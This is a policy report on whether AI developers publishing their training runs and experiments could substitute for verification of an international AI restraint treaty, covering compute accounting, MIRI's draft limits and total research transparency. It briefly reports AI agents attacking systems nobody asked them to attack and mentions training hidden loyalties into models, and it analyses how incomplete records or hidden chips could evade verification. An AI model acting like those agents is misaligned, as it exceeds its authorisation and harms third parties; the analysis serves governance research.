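# Could Voluntary Openness by AI Developers Replace Verification of International Restraint?

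## What verification does and what openness is supposed to replace

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process through which the members of an international agreement can judge each other's compliance. Arms-control treaties have relied on it for decades. It is now being discussed for artificial intelligence because researchers and the heads of some AI companies argue for a restraint agreement, in which states would agree to limit, slow or halt some kind of AI development.

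A state that signed such an agreement would want to know that the others were keeping it. The usual solution is a verification regime, meaning agreed rules, access and equipment that let the parties check each other's compliance without relying on trust. Alternatively, AI developers could publish their training runs (the long computations that produce a model), experiments and decisions, unless they state a reason for withholding something. This is called publishing by default, or radical transparency. The idea is that inspectors might be unnecessary if anyone can read what the developers are doing.

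### Why a promise is not enough

Harack and colleagues compare the position of two such states to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In an illustrative scoring, each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gives a state one point more than holding back, whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back.

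The trouble can arise even if neither side is greedy. If the 4 is changed to a 2, breaking the deal earns less than keeping it, so each state prefers to hold back provided the other does too. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is above one half. A state that puts the chance of its rival keeping the deal at 40 per cent will race, even if it sincerely wants the deal.

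Proof of restraint helps for different reasons in these two games. In the game of mutual fear, information can be enough, because a state that is confident in its rival's restraint has no reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state is tempted to race even when it knows its rival is holding back, so evidence helps only because states will respond to breaches they detect. Anyone who hopes that openness will secure an agreement therefore has to say which problem it is meant to solve. States seldom know which game their rival thinks it is playing, which is another reason to ask for proof.

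### The usual parts of a verification regime

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a convenient model. It committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroying their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Harack and colleagues cite it as a deal that became possible only after negotiators had new ways to verify missiles.

Verification under the INF Treaty began with declarations, which are a party's own unchecked statements of what it has or does. Each side gave the other lists of its missiles, launchers and bases. Each side also watched the other with satellites and intelligence services, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means, and the treaty barred both parties from interfering with them. Inspectors then went to the declared sites to compare the lists with what stood there, watched the missiles being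 destroyed, and kept a permanent post at the gate of one factory in each country. Either party could raise complaints in a joint commission.

The end of the treaty shows how much the parts depend on one another. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it relied on its own intelligence. Russia denied the accusation, the commission did not settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A verification regime produces evidence and a place to argue about it, but the parties still have to decide how to respond to a breach.

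Compliance with AI rules is hard to verify from outside. Satellites can find a data centre and its power supply, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about computation. They are more hopeful about cooperative verification, where one state (the "Prover") tries to demonstrate its compliance and another (the "Verifier") weighs all the available evidence. In most agreements between rivals, each state would have to play both roles.

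### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing relevant is missing. Suppose a traveller declares two bottles of wine and a camera on a customs form, and the officer opens the suitcase and finds exactly those items. The form passes a test of correctness, but the officer has learned very little about whether it is complete. The traveller may have a third bottle in a coat, or in a second suitcase that a friend is carrying through another exit. To check for completeness, the officer would have to search everywhere else goods could be, not just inspect what was declared.

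The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, assesses whether states' declarations are correct and complete. Both terms apply to AI with little change. Suppose a developer publishes accurate accounts of ten training runs and leaves out an eleventh. Every line of the record would pass an audit, but a reader who assumed it covered all of the developer's work would be misled.

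This gap matters more for restraint agreements than it does at customs, because the central promises in these agreements are mostly negative, such as not to do training runs above a certain size or work of a certain kind. One counterexample is enough to show that such a promise was broken, but true statements about permitted work can't show that it was kept, however many there are. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. Publication can add a lot of correct information without making the overall account much more complete. Whether it can do more for completeness is the harder half of the question about openness.

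### Three things people call transparency

A company that is voluntarily open decides what to release, when, and in how much detail, and it can change those decisions later. Readers may catch it contradicting itself, but they have no right to demand more documents.

The law can also require companies to disclose information. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its risks in a prospectus, and it can face penalties for leaving out something important. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The threat of penalties puts some pressure on companies to disclose fully, which is missing when disclosure is voluntary. But a foreign government can't count on another country's regulators to pursue an omission, especially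 when the omission suits that country's government.

Finally, one state can grant access to another, as the INF Treaty's parties did when they let in each other's inspectors. The state with doubts can then do some of the checking itself, under rules the other side can't quietly change. Verification regimes depend on this kind of access. This report examines the suggestion that companies' voluntary openness could replace it. Even good evidence that a company is open doesn't by itself show that a rival state has what inspection would give it.

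### Calls for restraint in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It cited the speed at which AI was now helping to build AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, which Amodei calls the key step for making any commitment verifiable. Second, companies in democratic countries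 agree on common standards and limits. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step.

The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding";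 Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. It gives a foreign government little assurance, because the auditors report to the company's own board and the terms, as Mascellino and Basu describe them, include no cap on development that Beijing could verify.

The US and Chinese governments have begun a dialogue on AI, but it has not yet covered verification. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) traces the dialogue to the May summit in Beijing, where the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for alerting each other to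 AI incidents. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) points out that they did not say what counts as an incident, and quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Such a channel carries declarations, in which each side reports what it chooses to, and nothing announced so far would let the other side look for unreported incidents. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the two countries must settle which incidents they have to report, how fast, and what should happen if one fails to. It listed risk grading and a wider international framework as the other likely subjects for November, but not checking whether reports were complete.

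Both governments had announced the next session of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it met separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and that the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer coordination on AI safety and human control over AI, but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor verification. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's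 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not describe any way to verify this either. On 24 November, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next session and did not report that one had met.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who recommend openness as an aid to restraint may mean either of two things.

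The strong claim is that openness makes verification unnecessary. A published record is a declaration, since the developer wrote it, but it is much longer than the lists diplomats exchange, grows every week, and has thousands of readers, some of whom compete with the developer or used to work for it. According to the strong claim, these differences are large enough that a state can rely on the record without inspectors.

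The weak claim is that openness makes verification cheaper or easier to agree on. It could be cheaper because inspectors who start from a detailed record know where to go and what to compare. It could be easier to agree on because openness eases what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state must reveal information to show that it complies, but believes that doing so makes it less secure. A state has less to fear from inspectors who will see what its companies have already published. But openness can also make verification cheaper and an agreement harder to reach. If only American companies published, China could check American compliance more cheaply, but Washington would have given away something it might have traded for access to Chinese laboratories.

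The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest to the strong claim with its 2026 proposal for total research transparency, at least in how much it would make public. But someone could support that much openness and still want inspectors. Amodei leans towards the weak claim, since in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposes bringing evaluators inside the companies but still treats compliance abroad as a separate and difficult problem. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also treat verification as a separate task, one that needs further research and testing before the two countries can agree on workable arrangements.

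Much of the strong claim's appeal is that openness could begin sooner than verification. Developers could start publishing next month, while Harack and colleagues judge that states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data-centre computation, much of it spent building and installing special hardware. But a company's decision to publish covers only its own work. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and they plan their verification methods to work even there.

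## Turning a promise of restraint into claims that can be checked

A developer that announces it is "holding back" may have stopped training large models, put off its next one until spring, or dropped a line of research that its staff think is dangerous. Each of these would leave different evidence. The company may also mean only that its managers feel more cautious than they did last year, which would leave no evidence. For this reason, Harack and colleagues set aside agreements solely about beliefs or intentions. A promise is verifiable, even in theory, only if keeping or breaking it has consequences that another party could observe. Anyone assessing a record therefore has to begin by restating the promise as claims that specify who did or didn't do what, how much, and when.

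Shih and colleagues describe this as turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary ways to verify such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worked through three goals: locating the chips used for AI, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that the results of a model's safety tests are authentic.

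Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might let developers proceed only with an internationally approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They judged that the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so they used a limit on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) as a stand-in. Compute is easier to measure than safety, but a state could stay under the limit and still build something dangerous.

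### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of AI far more capable than humans, has written out what such a treaty might contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

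- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may carry out further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10²³ operations.
- Developers must report any run above 10²² operations before it starts, give access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

The definitions matter as much as the numbers. A "training run" covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters by a learning method, so a developer can't escape the limit by calling its work fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a developer uses low-precision arithmetic, which lets chips do more operations per second, the draft applies whichever of two counting methods gives the higher total. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher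 and colleagues chose that size because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The paper describes its numbers as guesses. It sets the main limit slightly below the compute used to train models that were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The coalition's technical body could change the limits and authorise exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology. Under this draft, a checkable version of "we are holding back" would be something like "Between 1 January and 31 March, no entity within our jurisdiction carried out an unauthorised training run above the limit then in force."

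### Four kinds of claim

The claims that matter for restraint fall into four kinds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Claim | Example | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run took place | "We trained this model in March with 8 × 10²³ operations." | Logs, code and saved copies of the model, which an outsider can partly rerun | A rerun with different results, or too few chips to have done the work |
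| Nothing exceeded a limit | "No run this quarter exceeded 10²⁴ operations." | An account of nearly all the chips' work, and grounds for thinking there are no other chips | One larger run |
| Nothing began before a date | "We did not start training our next model before 1 January." | An account of what the chips and staff were doing until then | One earlier log or saved copy of the model |
| Nobody pursued a kind of research | "Nobody here worked on ways to train models with far less compute." | Interviews, resident auditors, and a lack of reports from well-protected whistleblowers | One experiment, draft paper or credible witness |

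A published record is best at showing that a training run took place, because the developer has the evidence and the claim covers a single event with a start and an end. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could attach to a finished model: identifiers for the data and code, the software versions and training settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the logs. The developer signs these statements and ties them to the exact file it releases, so nobody can swap in another model unnoticed. The signed statements could still be false, but if the developer also saved copies of the model during training, a checker could rerun short stretches and see whether the results match, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

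To show that nothing exceeded a limit, a developer has to account for everything its chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a breakdown from earlier work by Baker and colleagues that separates four questions: whether the declared work is described accurately, whether it complies with the rules, whether the known chips also did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared chips. A published record mostly helps with the first two.

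Spot checks have the same limitation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of a set of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however large the set is. This tests the records' correctness well, but if the developer compiled the set, the checks can't detect a run it left out. Their proposal addresses this by putting devices on the cables into and out of a data centre to fingerprint all the traffic, so the developer doesn't choose what is recorded. They leave undeclared chips outside the scope of their work.

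Sometimes a narrower negative claim is easier to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a company newsletter, gives the example of a claim that certain chips are doing only inference (running finished models) and no training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested checking this from outside by measuring the electric current that a chip draws. The researchers first recorded a baseline while the chip was idle or doing permitted inference, then looked for departures from it. Their monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within seconds. But it could miss hidden training if the operator had secretly trained a model during the baseline recording. The method gives good evidence about a chip that inspectors can reach, provided that someone has also checked the baseline.

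Developers routinely date their files, but those dates can't prove a claim about a start date. A date on a file, even one backed by a hash commitment (a published fingerprint of the file), shows that the file existed by then but doesn't rule out an earlier one. The parties also have to agree on what counts as starting. Under MIRI's definition, a small trial run would count because it adjusts a model's parameters, but months of collecting data would not. Requiring developers to report large runs in advance helps because inspectors can then be present at the start, but only for the runs that developers report.

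The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but doesn't require anyone to destroy larger models trained before it took effect. A developer caught with a large unreported model could therefore claim that it was trained before then. To rebut that claim, the other side would need evidence that the training happened after the agreement took effect.

Claims about research are the hardest to support, and even defining them is difficult. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence, and leaves a technical body to decide which projects qualify. Some of this work also leaves little physical trace. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but accept that an attempt to develop a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. They rely mainly on information from people, gathered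 through interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment, auditors inside high-risk organisations and protection for whistleblowers. This looks manageable if their estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies is roughly right. It becomes less manageable as AI systems take over more of the research, because there are fewer people to interview.

Published code could still expose a breach here. The draft allows runs above 10²² operations to use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done restricted research. The absence of such a method is much weaker evidence of compliance, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has stopped working on a subject or only stopped publishing on it.

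### How much a nearly complete record can hide

The usual answer to the problem of negative claims is compute accounting, which means matching the work a developer reports against the capacity of its chips. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre's operator keeps a register of what the chips did, lets others verify the entries, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The argument depends on how small the unverified share is compared with the limit.

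Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and that they average 40 per cent of that. The fleet performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day and 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow, is 0.3 per cent of the 90-day total. The whole fleet could finish it in about seven hours.

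Suppose the developer publishes a record that accounts for 95 per cent of this work, and every entry is true. The missing 5 per cent comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Size of run (operations) | Time on the whole fleet | Share of 90 days' work | Runs that fit in the missing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (needs approval above this) | 4 minutes | 0.003% | about 1,550 |
| 10²³ (post-training limit) | 42 minutes | 0.03% | about 155 |
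| 10²⁴ (limit for new models) | 7 hours | 0.3% | 15 |
| 10²⁶ (for comparison) | 29 days | 32% | 0 |

To exclude even one run of 10²⁴ operations by arithmetic alone, the record would have to cover about 99.7 per cent of the fleet's work. The comparison in the last row shows that a higher limit allows a less complete record. At 10²⁶ operations, 95 per cent would be enough. Negotiators might therefore prefer a high limit, but MIRI's paper gives a reason to keep it low, citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about a ninth as many in two years. The share of work that a record could safely omit would shrink by the same factor, from 0.3 per cent to less than 0.04 per cent.

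The example makes the record seem more useful than it would be, because it assumes that readers know the fleet's true total. If the chips averaged 42 per cent of their top speed and the developer reported 40, the report would leave out about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as the missing 5 per cent in the example. A checker would have to measure the chips' actual average speed, or show that the capacity reported as spare was not used.

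A hidden run also needn't use the whole fleet. About 320 of these chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in the full 90 days, and they could be in another building that the record doesn't mention. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. It is therefore uncertain whether a site of 320 chips would be found. Harack and colleagues add that secret chip production would make any accounting based on known chips misleading. But they say a country can't use the money and skilled people it puts into known factories for secret ones, so it's possible to estimate roughly how much production it could be hiding.

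### A company's record and a state's compliance

So far the example has involved one company, but an agreement would bind states. Under MIRI's draft, each state promises to stay within the limits itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. It keeps that promise only if every company, university, ministry and military unit stays within the limits. One company's record could prove that its state was in breach, by disclosing a run that was too large, but even a perfect record couldn't prove that the state was complying.

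Suppose the imaginary developer is one of five in its country, all with fleets of the same size. Four publish complete and accurate records and the fifth publishes nothing. The fifth fleet could carry out more than 300 runs of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A government could try to close this gap by requiring every developer to report, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight and verification. A foreign government would also want to know how the list of developers was drawn up. For this reason, MIRI's draft starts from chips and requires each state to register all its larger clusters, which no company could do from its own files. The state has to do this within 120 days, giving locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days.

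The most obvious gap in company records is military projects. Exempting them would make an agreement easier to check, but the claim would then be only that no civilian run exceeded the limit, which might not reassure a rival much. The draft doesn't exempt them, but it allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and more automated monitoring instead. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches rules that the United States and China might negotiate. It suggests that several of these rules may already need verification that can withstand deliberate evasion, especially if military projects aren't exempt.

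Foreign data centres cause a different problem because one company can operate in several countries. MIRI considers a company in one country whose employee, living in a second, operates chips in a third. Its draft makes each state responsible for the part that happens within its jurisdiction. The company's record might list the run only once, under the model's name. To match that record to chip registers, a government would need to know where each part of the work took place, and would have to ask the host country about any chips there that the company had rented but left out of its record.

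## What a developer would have to publish

A developer could publish anything from a short report on a finished model to nearly everything its researchers write and run. Publishing more would let outsiders check more of the claims in a restraint agreement, but it would also place a greater burden on the developer.

### Reports on finished models

The leading AI companies already publish system cards with their new models, describing each model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which explain why the company considers the remaining danger acceptable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed somewhat fuller disclosure. Companies would announce when a model in development reached a major new capability, without having to explain how. They would also publish the goals they train their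 models to follow, along with redacted arguments for the models' safety.

This would protect trade secrets, but a foreign government would learn little about restraint from it. The reports mostly describe what a model can do and how safe it is, whereas the main limits in MIRI's draft are on how much computation goes into it. System cards also come late, because the major models spend months inside the company before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. A state that relied on system cards would learn of a training run long after it ended, and might never learn of a model that the company kept to itself.

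### Letting rivals use internal models

Companies could also let outsiders use models they haven't released. Under a 2026 proposal for "internal model transparency", a company that used a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at rival companies. The main purpose is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. If Anthropic built a model that was very good at coding, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind could use it to develop better models, so Anthropic would gain less of an advantage. The proposal's author also thinks countries could verify each other's compliance fairly easily, because the United States would only have to confirm that a model available to researchers at a Chinese company was also available to American companies.

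As the author acknowledges, a company sharing its models with rivals could give them a weakened version or charge a prohibitive price. It could also leave a model off the shared service, and its rivals couldn't tell from the service that anything was missing. Rivals could independently examine the models the company admits to having, and could do so early, since *Model access for third parties* predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. But using a model doesn't reveal how much computation went into training it.

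This kind of access has some precedent. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety tests. But in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

### Publishing the experiments themselves

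A few developers already publish most of their process. One of the most open is Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang created at Stanford University in 2024. Its full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the project publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), copies of the models saved during training, the data recipe and the code.

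Marin also publishes during the work. Its largest run so far, Marin 535B-A23B, started in August 2026 and finished its main training on 5 November. The team publicly predicted the result from runs 300 times smaller, and anyone could follow the training on a live dashboard. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains the design and links to public reports of faults, including a numerical error that affected about one step in 10,000 in one run in ten. Outsiders do look at this material. Marin recalls in a retrospective that they saw sudden jumps in the model's prediction error during an earlier run, and some told the team it was doomed.

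The record is detailed enough for a reader to estimate how much compute the training used. The new model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), and trained on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. That gives 6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³), or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is two and a half times the limit in MIRI's draft. If the draft were in force and nobody had authorised the run, Marin's own record would be enough to prove a breach.

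A reader can also check whether the account is physically plausible. Dial reports that the team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and planned about 80 days of training. To finish on schedule, each chip would have had to average about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is believable, since it is less than half the top speed of the older H100. But it also means the chips could have done more work, and these totals don't show whether the spare capacity was idle or used for something else.

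Marin's record covers much more than its final runs. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes 152 source datasets and just over 1,000 small training experiments that helped the team decide how to mix them. The list of sources, the processing code and a dataset of the experiments are public. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the team tracked more than 100 further-trained versions of Snowball, a smaller model, along with the data, code and design decisions for each. The line that led to the released version includes only 14 models, so readers can also see a lot of abandoned work.

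Even so, readers have to take the record's completeness on trust. Marin says it captures all its experiments as issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but nobody outside the project has a list to compare them with. Marin's index, *Selected Experiment Reports*, links experiments to their measurements and conclusions but covers only some of them. Marin also warns that its retrospective on its first 8-billion-parameter model was written afterwards and "may contain minor inaccuracies". There is no sign that Marin is hiding anything. But it has no treaty to evade, so its thoroughness is weak evidence of how complete a company's record would be under a restraint agreement.

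The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), another non-profit, publishes its record along with the finished model. Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced its flagship models in November 2025. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, they have 7 and 32 billion parameters and came with full training data, code, intermediate copies, training logs and a technical report. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five much smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* counts 1,707 copies saved at regular intervals during training, so a checker could rerun short stretches of the training. Ai2 also released logs and some shorter experiments on the models' design. Other developers are open to varying degrees. Interconnects lists the fully open Swiss model Apertus and a model from the chip-maker AMD that comes with copies from several stages of training.

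None of these developers is at the frontier. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters and took about a week to pretrain on 128 chips, which by the same rule of thumb is less than 10²³ operations. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best downloadable models of similar size. Dial describes Marin's 535-billion-parameter model as approaching the frontier, but it used slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI counted as near the frontier back in August 2025. Marin is also small. It grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year, according to Hall (2026), *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Marin shows that ten people with donated chips can run a large project in public, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company with thousands of staff and fierce competitors would do the same.

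### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project wants total research transparency at the frontier as part of Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, the aim is to replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. Nearly all frontier research would become public immediately, including algorithms, code and documentation. Model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret.

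The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, who can send any request, but only verified outputs from the models can come out. Research and development (R&D) data centres host all training runs and experiments. Each is a campus where several technology companies own and operate separate facilities.

Information on an R&D campus goes into three databases:

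- The opaque internal database contains model weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs), some datasets and some training settings. Nobody can view it directly, not even the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database contains everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people inside the campus's security boundary have direct access.
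- The public database records all the information that enters or leaves the campus, including what researchers do on its computers.

Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and anything released would go into the public database. They could also buy computing time on the campus and work with the same access as a company's researchers. They could watch a model's error fall during training, run experiments on partly trained models, or have an AI system search the internal database and write a short report.

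### What the outgoing limit protects

The AI Futures Project proposes limiting everything that leaves the campus for the public to a shared channel of about 1 megabyte a second, mainly to stop someone from smuggling out the weights. It also proposes auctioning the channel's capacity and copying everything sent through it to a free public database.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, take up 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes. Copying them out at the limit of 10⁶ bytes a second would take 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days, using the whole channel. A thief who could use only 1 per cent of the channel without attracting attention would need more than six years. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 23 days to about six. The limit therefore gives guards time to notice a theft but doesn't make theft impossible.

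The bandwidth limit gives almost no protection to anything small. The channel could carry more than 80 gigabytes a day, so 100 megabytes of code would get out in under two minutes. The AI Futures Project accepts this and expects the public to see almost all algorithms immediately. The limit also doesn't cover the weights that the campus sends to inference data centres, because sending them requires a much faster connection. That connection and the inference data centres would need their own defences.

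The limit would also affect honest readers. If the internal record grew by more than 80 gigabytes a day, nobody outside could download all of it to look for gaps. Outside readers would have to rely on people at the site, on summaries written by AI systems, or on whatever parts other people had paid to download.

### The alternatives and how much they would leak

The AI Futures Project compares its proposal with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a security boundary with American and Chinese auditors, and the public sees only reports that both sides have approved. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors must stay on site and can't send information out. The third is to ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power, much as MIRI proposes.

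| Proposal | What the public could see of the research | New training runs | Algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything | Allowed | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, perhaps with redactions | Allowed | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Allowed | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | No large-scale research to see | Banned | Not applicable |

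The percentages are very rough guesses by people who say they aren't security experts. Even total research transparency would leak only about two thirds of progress, because some of it consists of better datasets, which would stay secret. Filtering would reduce the leakage by just 20 percentage points, mainly because researchers who leave the site take what they remember with them. To reduce leakage much further, a company would have to stop its researchers from leaving, which would make hiring difficult.

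### Why the plan still has inspectors

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on verification as well as openness. Any transparency arrangement under the plan must let the United States and China verify a slowdown without trusting each other. On the R&D campuses, auditors and monitoring devices from both governments make sure that the companies' data centres log what they do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments must first trace the world's existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. The technology to monitor these sites would take another one or two years to get ready. Readers could trust the plan's public record largely because of this verification.

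The project's main reason for publishing so much is to improve government decisions, rather than to verify compliance. It thinks independent experts need to be able to read the evidence, because otherwise the only well-informed advisers would work for the companies that governments were regulating. Its second reason is that secrecy makes it easier for companies and governments to abuse their power, for example by training hidden loyalties into a model. It also expects openness to help with compliance, because a cheat might outwit a small team of overworked auditors but would find it much harder to predict what thousands of strangers might do with the logs.

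Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, makes this last point more strongly. She argues that once people agree a practice is dangerous, full openness would make it "almost trivial" to verify whether companies were avoiding it. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which information to ask for, or wait while companies redacted their answers, as METR had to. Regulators wouldn't need to foresee every loophole, because knowledgeable outsiders could object straight away if a company broke the spirit of a rule. Cotra thinks researchers at rival companies would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a reason to speak up.

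This is convincing for work that appears in the record. But Cotra's argument assumes that all the relevant work is on the campus and in the logs. In Plan A, the auditors, devices and chip tracing make this assumption reasonable. If a company merely promised to publish everything, compliance would be easy to see only for as long as it kept that promise.

Cotra doesn't expect total research transparency to happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She thinks a limited arrangement based on outside auditors is more likely. METR is trying to develop one, and she especially likes the idea of embedded evaluators, who would work inside companies much as Amodei proposes.

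### The costs of publishing

The leading company would lose the most by giving up its trade secrets. Marin can publish a better training method without losing any customers, but a company that depended on its methods to stay ahead would hand them to its competitors. The AI Futures Project sees some advantage in this, because companies would have less reason to race for secrets they couldn't keep. It still expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to object. Leaked methods could also help covert projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about such projects.

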